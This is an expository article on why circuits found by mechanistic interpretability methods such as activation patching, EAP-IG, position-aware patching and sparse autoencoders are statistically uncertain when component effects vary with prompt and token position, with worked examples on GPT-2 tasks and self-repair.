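# Why Circuits Are Statistically Hard to Identify When Activations Depend on Context

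## Circuits and how they are measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model learns its procedures during training, which adjusts its millions or billions of weights until it predicts text well, so researchers have to work out those procedures from the finished network. They often report a circuit, a small subset of the network's parts and connections that they claim carries out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence.

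To find a circuit, researchers interfere with one part of the network as it processes a prompt and measure how much the output changes. The size of the change varies between prompts because the network's activations depend on the text. So they repeat the measurement on a sample of prompts, average the results for each part, and keep the parts with the largest averages. A different sample would give somewhat different averages and perhaps a different circuit. For this reason, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) argues that a circuit is a statistical estimate, and observes that researchers seldom report its uncertainty.

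### The transformer as a graph

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer adds to. A layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and one MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) write the attention step as addition. If x is the stream entering a layer and y is the sum of the outputs of that layer's heads, the stream becomes x + y. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for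 each token in its vocabulary, and then rescales the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is any intermediate value the network computes, such as the output vector of one head at one position. Activations are recomputed for every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

Since heads and MLP blocks only add to the stream, the input to each one is the sum of the outputs of everything before it. We can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the components (heads and MLP blocks), and an edge from component u to component v represents the term that u's output contributes to v's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on circuits, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across 12 layers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that it has 32,491 edges. The number is that high because each head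 has three separate inputs (its query, key and value), and an edge can run to each of them.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that links the input tokens to the logits. Heads and MLP blocks serve as the units partly for convenience. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components, since single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers therefore use finer units, such as neurons or learned features, but the measurements below work the same way for any unit.

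### Three standard tasks

In this literature, a task consists of pairs of prompts and a metric. Each pair has a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour being studied and a corrupted prompt that differs from it only as much as needed to remove or reverse that behaviour. Three tasks appear very often in this work.

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a bottle of milk to | "Mary" is the clear favourite in the first; "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely in the second |
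| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | The key on the cabinet | "are" gives way to "is" |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | Two-digit endings above 41 lose their advantage over earlier ones |

Researchers usually generate such prompts in bulk from templates, which are sentences with slots for names, places or numbers. Wang and colleagues built their IOI prompts from 15 templates.

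The usual metric for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here logit("Mary") − logit("John"). Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a logit difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

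Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two practical advantages of the metric. First, if a component raises the logits of all names equally, its effect cancels out in the subtraction, so the metric isolates the choice between the two names. Second, components add their outputs to a common stream, so a component can easily shift the logit difference by a fixed amount, whereas its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. According to the paper, adding 2 to one logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

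The greater-than task has many correct answers, so it needs a different metric. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) introduced the task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* and measured performance by the probability difference, which is the total probability of all endings later than the start year minus the total for the rest. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. The behaviour therefore varies a good deal between prompts of one template, even without any intervention on the model's components.

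### Activation patching

The basic experiment, activation patching, replaces one activation with its value from another prompt. For a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′, it goes as follows.

1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on x and records the metric m.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs the model on x′ and stores its activations.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on x again but overwrites one activation with the stored value from x′. Everything downstream of that point recomputes as usual, and the researcher records m once more.

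The effect score is the difference between the two recorded values:

S(e, x, x′) = m(patched run) − m(clean run)

Here e is the component or edge under study. Suppose the logit difference on an IOI prompt is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.9 after a researcher patches one head. The head's effect score on that pair of prompts is −0.6. A negative score means that the head was helping. Scores can also be positive, because Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that push against the correct name, and corrupting those heads increases the logit difference. When e is an edge from u to v, v receives the corrupted version of u's output, while every other component that reads from u still receives the clean version.

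Patching can also run in the opposite direction, by inserting an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. This is called denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023) use it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, copies an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The effect score S uses the other direction, which practitioners call noising, and tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour.

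Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two heads, A and B, that feed a third component, C. If C needs both heads, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising detects both, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, denoising either head restores the behaviour, but noising either one changes nothing because the other still works. Noising then gives each head an effect score of about zero, even though noising both would break the behaviour.

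The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction of patching, because patching can only detect components that respond differently to x and x′. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that respond to which leader is named. It misses components that represent the fact that the sentence is about a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because both prompts share these features. An effect score therefore applies to a component for a particular prompt and method of corruption, and it can change considerably when any of the three changes, as the next section shows.

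### Fast approximations

Exact patching takes a lot of computation. Méloux and colleagues count two complete runs of the model for every edge on every prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. Most researchers use an approximation instead.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric would change if one nudged the input of a component slightly. Write z for the output of u in the clean run and z′ for its output in the corrupted run. EAP then estimates the effect of patching the edge from u to v as

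(z′ − z) · ∇m(x)

where ∇m(x) is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. In words, it multiplies the change in the activation by the local sensitivity of the output. One run on the corrupted prompt and one forward and one backward pass on the clean prompt give the scores of all edges at once. (Hanna and colleagues compute the gradient of a loss, which is the metric times −1, so the signs of their scores are the reverse of those of S.)

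The gradient at one point poorly predicts the effect of a large change when the response curves or flattens. Suppose the metric depends on a single activation z, and equals z when z is between 0 and 1 and 1 when z is higher. Let z be 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Exact patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, which gives the edge a score of −1. EAP gives it a score of zero because the gradient at z = 3 is zero.

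EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced, is a repair for this. It keeps the activation difference but replaces the single gradient by an average of gradients at K points on the straight line between the two inputs:

(z′ − z) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇m(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, K

The method blends the token vectors at the input, because two sentences cannot be blended as text. In the toy case, where the activation is itself the input, using five steps places one of the five gradients on the sloping part of the curve and gives an estimate of −0.6. More steps bring the estimate closer to −1. Hanna and colleagues also chose five steps for GPT-2 small. A second variant interpolates between activations within the network, layer by layer, and needs more computation as the model gets deeper.

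EAP-IG improves on EAP, though unevenly. Across six tasks, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from exact patching, higher than EAP's on every task. On subject-verb agreement, EAP found no working circuit until Hanna and colleagues allowed it 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the connection from the input to the first MLP block, without which GPT-2 small can do little. But on IOI, EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference both stalled at around 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 80%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found the input version of EAP-IG best on average in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares methods across several models and tasks.

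Surprisingly, exact patching did not always perform best in that comparison. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that, like the approximations, it scores each edge alone, even though the effect of corrupting many edges together need not equal the sum of the separate effects.

### From scores to a circuit

Researchers typically score every edge on every prompt pair in their dataset, average each edge's scores, keep the edges with the largest averages, and test whether the resulting circuit still does the task. They usually rank edges by absolute value so that edges that work against the behaviour can enter the circuit alongside those that support it. Hanna and colleagues then delete any component left without an incoming or outgoing connection, and they aim for circuits with 1–2% of the edges. ACDC, a well-known algorithm, instead removes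 edges one at a time as long as the output barely changes, and other methods use gradient descent to find which edges they can drop. All of these methods derive a single graph from a finite set of prompts.

Statisticians call the quantity that a procedure is trying to estimate its estimand. In the pipeline above it is the mean effect score over a population of prompt pairs:

μ(e) = E[S(e, X, X′)]

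The expectation is taken over the population from which the pairs (X, X′) are drawn. The average over the n pairs in a dataset estimates μ(e). A selection rule then turns thousands of these estimates into yes-or-no decisions about what to include in the circuit.

Talk of "the IOI circuit" tends to hide both the researcher's choice of population and the error introduced by approximating the scores. For IOI, the population may be every sentence that 15 templates can generate from a list of names, places and objects, with one rule for corrupting them. Adding a sixteenth template or altering the rule may change μ(e) even though the model stays the same. If a researcher computes the scores with EAP, collecting more prompts brings the average closer to the mean EAP score, but that mean is not the same as μ(e), and more data can't remove the difference.

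### Testing a circuit and comparing two

The standard test of a circuit is faithfulness. The researcher runs the model on clean prompts, feeds corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit, and sees how much of the behaviour survives. With m now averaged over the prompts,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the metric with only the circuit left intact, m(G) is the metric for the full model, and m(∅) is the metric for the empty circuit, with everything corrupted. Mueller and colleagues prefer this form because it gives its two landmarks a meaning: at 0 the circuit recovers nothing beyond the corrupted baseline, and at 1 it matches the full model. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit 0.1 and the circuit 3.0, faithfulness is 2.9/3.4, or about 0.85, which happens to be the level that Hanna and colleagues asked of their circuits.

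Hanna, Liu and Variengien ran a version of this test on the original greater-than circuit, using a simpler ratio with no baseline. With the rest of the model on corrupted input, they measured a probability difference of 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the full model's 81.7%. When they instead corrupted the circuit and left the rest clean, the difference fell to −36.6%. These results suggest that the circuit was close to sufficient for the task and, on that dataset, necessary.

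Faithfulness scores can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components working against the behaviour can outperform the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in a small model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness differently, as the distance between model and circuit averaged over examples, so lower is better. Researchers also disagree about which edges to leave intact. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which preserves only the edges the algorithm selected, from source-level evaluation, which preserves every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge and so tests a much larger circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*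 (2024) found that even small changes in procedure can shift the score substantially.

Faithfulness compares a circuit with the model. To compare two circuits with each other, researchers mostly use the Jaccard index, the number of edges that the circuits share divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. For partly overlapping circuits of equal size, it is lower than the fraction of edges they share. Two circuits of 100 edges with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33, and they would need to share about 89 edges to reach 0.8.

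Two circuits also overlap somewhat by luck. If someone draws two circuits of k edges each, at random, from a model with p edges, the expected number of shared edges is k²/p, and the index comes to about

(k²/p) / (2k − k²/p) = k / (2p − k)

For circuits with 5% of the edges, the chance level is 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026. In GPT-2 small, that is roughly 81 shared edges between two circuits of about 1,625 edges each. For circuits with 1% of the edges, the chance level is about 0.005.

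Real circuits tend to overlap more than random ones because some edges, like the one from the input to the first MLP block, matter for nearly everything the model does. Hanna and colleagues often found an edge index of 0.05 to 0.15 between tasks with no obvious relation, compared with about 0.4 between close variants of the same task. An index of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism, even though it is well above chance for small circuits.

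Moderate overlap between two circuits also doesn't show whether one can perform the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a given capital with one for naming the category of a given thing ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"). The circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58, calculated from shared components instead of edges. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index cannot reflect this difference because it is symmetric.

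## Why a component's effect changes with the input and the token position

A trained transformer has the same weights and the same possible connections between components on every prompt, but it computes from the prompt how strongly one component's output affects another. A connection that carries the answer on one prompt may therefore carry almost nothing on the next. Removing one component may also change what other components do, and that change depends on the prompt too.

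### Attention weights and inactive neurons

An attention head reads a value vector from each position up to its own and outputs a weighted sum of them. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give the standard formula for the output at position t, which in slightly different notation is

zₜ = W Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, with aₜⱼ = exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d)

Here vⱼ and kⱼ are the value and key vectors at position j, qₜ is the query vector at position t, d is the length of the keys, and W is a fixed matrix. The attention weights aₜⱼ are positive and sum to 1. The head recomputes them for every prompt by comparing its query with each key.

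If patching an earlier component changes the value vector at position j by Δv but leaves the queries and keys alone, the head's output changes by aₜⱼ W Δv, so the attention weight aₜⱼ scales the edge's effect. Suppose the head can attend to only two positions, and the scores (the terms inside the exponential) are 4 for position j and 0 for the other. The weights are then about 0.98 and 0.02. On a prompt where the scores are swapped, the same Δv at position j has an effect about 55 times smaller. In the IOI circuit, the heads that Wang and colleagues call name movers attend from the end of the sentence to a name and copy it into the output, so the effect of an edge into one of these heads from a given position depends on whether the head attends there.

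An edge can also act through the query or a key, which changes the attention weights themselves. For a small change in its own score, a weight a changes at the rate a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when a is 0.98. A small change in score therefore barely affects a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token, though a large enough change can still shift that attention elsewhere. EAP can miss the effect of such a large change because it uses a single gradient.

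MLP blocks can also pass on or suppress a component's effect, depending on the input. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function. The simplest such function, ReLU, outputs zero for any negative sum and leaves positive sums unchanged. If the sum is −2, an upstream component that raises it to −1 doesn't change the neuron's output. On a prompt where the sum is 3, the same increase raises the output by 1. The gradient through the neuron is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

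EAP can likewise miss the effect of a patch large enough to turn the neuron on. GPT-2 uses a smoother activation function called GELU, but the problem remains because GELU's gradient is close to zero for strongly negative sums.

### Two heads, either of which suffices

Noising a head has no effect if another head performs the same function, which can happen on some prompts but not others. For example, a model might give the right answer, worth 1 on the metric, whenever at least one of two heads, A and B, supplies it. In half of the prompts only A is active, and in the other half both are. The table shows how much removing heads lowers the metric, which is the effect score with its sign reversed.

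| Removed | Only A active | Both active | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean effect of removing A is 0.5, but the effect is not 0.5 on any single prompt. Averaging over more prompts would make the estimate more precise, but it would still hide the fact that A is indispensable on half of the prompts and replaceable on the rest. The mean also depends on the mix of prompts. If both heads were active on 90% of them, the mean would fall to 0.1, and a selection rule might drop A from the circuit even though the model had not changed.

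Head B scores zero everywhere, so no rule that ranks heads by these scores would keep it. The faithfulness test would not reveal the omission either, because A alone gives the right answer on every prompt. Only removing both heads shows that B can also produce the right answer.

We can isolate what the single scores miss by subtracting them from the joint cost:

interaction = cost(A and B) − cost(A) − cost(B)

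The interaction is 0 where only A is active and 1 where both are. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, find such terms in activation patching generally. They use causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. They show that a component's score combines its own effect with interaction terms that depend on the states of other components. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, some components whose importance depends on other components look irrelevant, and others look more important than they are. Changing the estimator or the unit of analysis does not reliably remove the interaction terms, because each remedy has its own failures.

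### Self-repair

In the example, B was already active before anyone removed A. Real models also contain components that contribute little until another one is disabled. In 2022, Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small and found that other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of their function. They suspected that this was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any one of them.

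McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer, overwriting its output with its outputs from 15 other prompts, and let everything downstream recompute.

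McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also harm later layers that rely on it. Later layers changed their outputs in a way that offset the loss. In the paper's examples, an attention layer downstream of the ablated one began to contribute much more, a behaviour the paper names after the Hydra, which grows new heads. Late MLP blocks also offset the loss. They lower the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, and lower it less when an attention layer that supports the answer is missing. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be a necessary cause of self-repair.

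The compensation was quite regular in places. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line fitted to the direct effects accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation between prompts. Patching scores can still vary widely, because they measure the total effect, which is what remains after compensation. If a layer has a direct effect of 1.0 and the rest of the network restores between 0.6 and 0.8 of it, the compensation varies by about 14% on either side of its midpoint. The total effect then ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, which is about 33% on either side of its midpoint. The relative variation in effect scores therefore grows as compensation becomes more complete.

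Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text instead of one set of factual prompts. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, they ablated each head in turn on a million tokens. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

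Many heads showed self-repair on average, including heads in the last layer, but the amount varied from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for single heads of Pythia-410M and found that repair ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed, so the model did better on some tokens without the head. For one head with substantial direct effects, the size of its contribution hardly predicted the effect of removing it. McGrath and colleagues had also seen a poor correlation when they removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had thought this might be because removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, but the correlation was still poor when they removed single heads.

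Part of this variation comes from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model then divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no later components to react, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after removal, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Let S/S′ be 1.02 and ΔDE be −0.5. If the correct token has a logit of 5, removing the head lowers it by 0.41. If the logit is 15, because other components support the answer more strongly, removing the same head lowers it by only 0.21. By a rough measure, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head mattered most.

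Individual MLP neurons account for more of the repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7. If removing the head also silences the neuron, the logit falls by only 0.3. On many tokens, a few neurons did most of the repair, but these neurons differed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. There was therefore no fixed set of backup neurons that a researcher could add to the circuit.

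Some of what looks like self-repair may be a by-product of the experiment. Ablation can produce combinations of activations that no real text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that a model's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally operates. The size of the normalisation effect, for example, depends on the kind of ablation, and overwriting a head's output with zeros disturbed the scaling most. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factors fixed.

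They also doubt that self-repair harms circuit discovery much. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they would still rank near the top even if self-repair cut their scores by a large fraction, and the errors would mostly affect borderline cases. This argument is reasonable when self-repair is incomplete, but the best-studied circuit contains an exception.

### Finding backups and holding them still

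The exception is IOI in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) removed the three main name mover heads together, and the logit difference of 2.57 on their prompts changed by only 0.28. Eight backup heads compensated for the rest of the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that it may be impossible to find a backup by examining components one at a time in the intact model. They construct a model in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have identical activations, identical gradients and no effect when removed alone. Any score computed from those three quantities is therefore the same for both, however many prompts are used.

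They address this by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of primary components, and ranking candidates by how much their effect grows. An irrelevant component has little effect both times. On IOI, where the primary components are the name mover heads, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40%, somewhat below the 50% expected by chance, when the team instead removed other trios of heads chosen to do similar damage at similar depth. The method requires a known primary set, and IOI is unusual because earlier researchers had already documented both the name movers and their backups.

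*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, borrowed from philosophical work on causation. In preemption, one cause forestalls another. For example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that Billy's rock would have shattered a moment later, so the bottle breaks whether or not she throws. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits it, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Similarly, in a network, we can patch the component of interest while pinning some downstream components to their values from the clean run, so that they cannot compensate.

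On IOI, pinning reversed the ranking of the primary name movers and their backups. With ordinary patching, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. With pinning, averaged over different choices of pinned components, the backups had an effect of 0.60 and the primary name movers 1.16. Ordinary patching had ranked the heads that perform the task in the intact model well below their replacements, a much larger error than misplacing a borderline component.

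Pinning cannot solve the two-head problem in every context. It keeps B as it was in the clean run, so removing A has an effect of 1 if B was dormant but still has no effect if B was already active. Detecting that kind of redundancy requires removing A and B together. This may help explain the results of the discovery algorithm in *Slaying the Hydra*, which patches sets of heads and gradually makes the sets smaller. Starting with sets improved the resulting circuits on all three models tested. Pinning every eligible head made the circuits worse by every measure on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it produced circuits that were less faithful but whose removal did less harm to other tasks.

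### Layers that partly cancel in ordinary runs

Self-repair appears only when someone intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in models without intervention. They recorded the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of layers, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2 on average, so each layer undid part of what the previous one had written. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the strength of the next layer's opposition also changed.

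The amount of cancellation depends on the token. Patrawala and colleagues counted a pair of neighbouring layers as cancelling when their similarity was below −0.1. In text from Llama 3.1 8B, they found an average of 12.4 cancelling pairs at line breaks and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation tended to have high counts, perhaps because their meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text. The count also rose by about one with each additional thousand tokens of context.

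If the next layer removes part of a component's output, and removes more at some tokens than at others, the component's net effect should vary across tokens. Patrawala and colleagues did not compute circuits, so they do not show how much this changes effect scores. They did not find the pattern in two model families, one of which was GPT-2. Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, so its results may understate how much effects vary in other models.

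### Effects at different token positions

The same component runs at every token position, but its effect can differ between positions. In the IOI prompt about Mary and John, a head may help detect the repeated name at the second "John" and do nothing useful at "store". Automatic methods usually still add up an edge's scores over all positions to get one number for the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues describe two errors that this causes.

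When an edge's scores are summed across positions, scores of opposite sign cancel. An edge that scores −0.8 at one position and +0.7 at another sums to −0.1, so it ranks below an edge that scores −0.2 at a single position and zero elsewhere. Summing can also favour edges with small effects at many positions. An edge that scores −0.05 at each of 20 positions totals −1.0 and ranks above an edge that scores −0.8 at the one position that determines the answer.

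To see how often this matters, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI by EAP score, combining scores across positions in different ways. When opposite signs could cancel within a prompt, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed from those in a ranking that used absolute values at every position. Rankings made by a single method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. For the other error, they compared summing the absolute scores over positions with taking only the largest. The top edges differed by 17.5% between these methods and by 3.6% between subsets of the data. Changing how positions were combined therefore changed more than four times as many top edges as changing the data did, and a larger sample would not reduce the disagreement between methods.

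An alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), treats the same edge at different positions as separate edges. It also adds edges between positions, which ordinary EAP leaves out. An attention head at position t receives a key and a value from each position up to t, and a query from position t itself.

1. It substitutes the vector's value from the corrupted run and recomputes the head's output with the attention formula.
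2. It multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient of the metric with respect to that output.

PEAP computes the first step exactly, so it captures a large shift of attention inside the head that a gradient through the attention weights could miss. It approximates only the head's effect on the rest of the network.

On the greater-than task, PEAP circuits were as faithful as position-blind circuits but had orders of magnitude fewer edges, partly because a position-blind circuit that keeps an edge must keep it at every position.

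Greater-than suits this method because all its prompts have the same number of tokens, and the fifth token plays the same role in each. Most datasets lack this alignment, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and call the list of spans a schema. They sum an edge's scores within a span and then average over prompts, so "subject" can cover "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another. Language models can write and apply the schemas. On IOI, greater-than and a test of gender bias, circuits from automatic schemas were about as faithful as those from schemas designed by people, provided that the model writing the schema was given information about which tokens most influenced the output.

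A schema brings back some of the averaging that PEAP was meant to avoid, because scores can still cancel within a span. Where the spans begin and end also matters. In the greater-than task, the human schema and the better automatic schema both separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two. The weaker automatic schema put all four digits in one span, and its small circuits were less faithful. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so a schema with separate spans for the indirect object and the subject could not cover both "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary".

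### Neighbouring tokens as samples

Researchers who study running text instead of templates often measure an effect at every token. Each token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so neighbouring measurements share much of their information, and a 500-token document provides fewer than 500 independent measurements.

A standard formula shows what this costs. If every pair among n measurements has the same correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

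n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. With n = 500 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 10. Ten thousand tokens from the same document would still be worth no more than 10, because the expression can never exceed 1/ρ. Real correlations usually weaken with distance, which makes the loss less severe, but a new document still adds more information than the next paragraph of an old one.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how much of the activation vector at one token in two pretrained language models can be written as a combination of the vectors at preceding tokens. A context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, 500 random directions would account for only about 12%. But effect scores may be less correlated between tokens than activations are, so we can't use the 80% figure to set ρ.

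Lubana and colleagues also found that activations are non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties change along the text. The correlation between tokens a fixed distance apart depended on their position in the text. The intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the activations at a given position, grew steadily with position. Both measures stayed nearly constant in an artificial stationary signal they used for comparison.

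Dependence and non-stationarity require different responses. If neighbouring tokens are correlated but follow the same distribution, a researcher can compensate by sampling more documents. If a component's mean effect at token 20 differs from its mean effect at token 900, more documents only improve the estimate of an average over positions, and that average changes with text length. The researcher then has to report effects by position or say which positions the estimand covers.

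### Sparse autoencoders and stationarity

The same issue affects the learned features from which some researchers build circuits. These features often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that learns to write each activation vector as a combination of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training minimises a sum over tokens:

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − D zₜ‖² + λ R(zₜ) )

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, D is the dictionary, zₜ holds the feature strengths, and R is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most of those strengths at zero.

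Lubana and colleagues read this objective in Bayesian terms. Minimising a penalty is equivalent to maximising a prior probability proportional to exp(−λR), so a sum of penalties over tokens corresponds to a product of probabilities:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λ R(zₜ))

When a joint probability factors like this, the variables are independent, and because R is the same for every t, they all have the same distribution. The SAE therefore assumes that the features at one token carry no information about those at the next, and that a late token needs no more features than an early one. Measured activations contradict both assumptions.

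A prior is only a starting assumption, so an SAE can still learn correlated features if fitting the data requires them. The limit on the number of active features is a stricter constraint. Lubana and colleagues prove that when this limit is no greater than the number of directions in which activations can vary locally, an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for some nearby activations. A feature could therefore drop out of a circuit between two prompts even though the underlying activation hardly changed. The circuit would then vary because of the choice of units, not because of the model's computation.

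An alternative to standard SAEs, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that the earlier context predicts and a new part perpendicular to it. Only the new part has to be sparse and uncorrelated over time. In the reported results, the predictable part follows slow changes, such as the boundaries between events in a story, which standard SAEs capture poorly. These results don't show whether circuits built from these parts would vary less between prompts.

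### Attribution graphs for single prompts

If connection strengths depend on the prompt, one option is to explain a single prompt instead of averaging over many. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2025 with attribution graphs, the main tool in their circuit tracing work. They first replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features trained to approximate what the blocks compute. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. For the chosen prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values the model computed, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

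With these quantities frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. One feature's contribution to another is the source feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and the graph uses this product as the strength of the edge between them. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and reaches a later feature only through a head with an attention weight of 0.9, and the remaining weights along the path multiply to 0.5. The edge has a strength of 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. This number has no sampling error because it describes one prompt. The researchers then prune the graph to a readable size and test it by intervening on features in the original model.

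Freezing attention simplifies the graph, but the graph then shows only what moved along an attention head, not why the head attended where it did. The graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, so a backup feature would have no node even if it would produce the behaviour when another feature failed.

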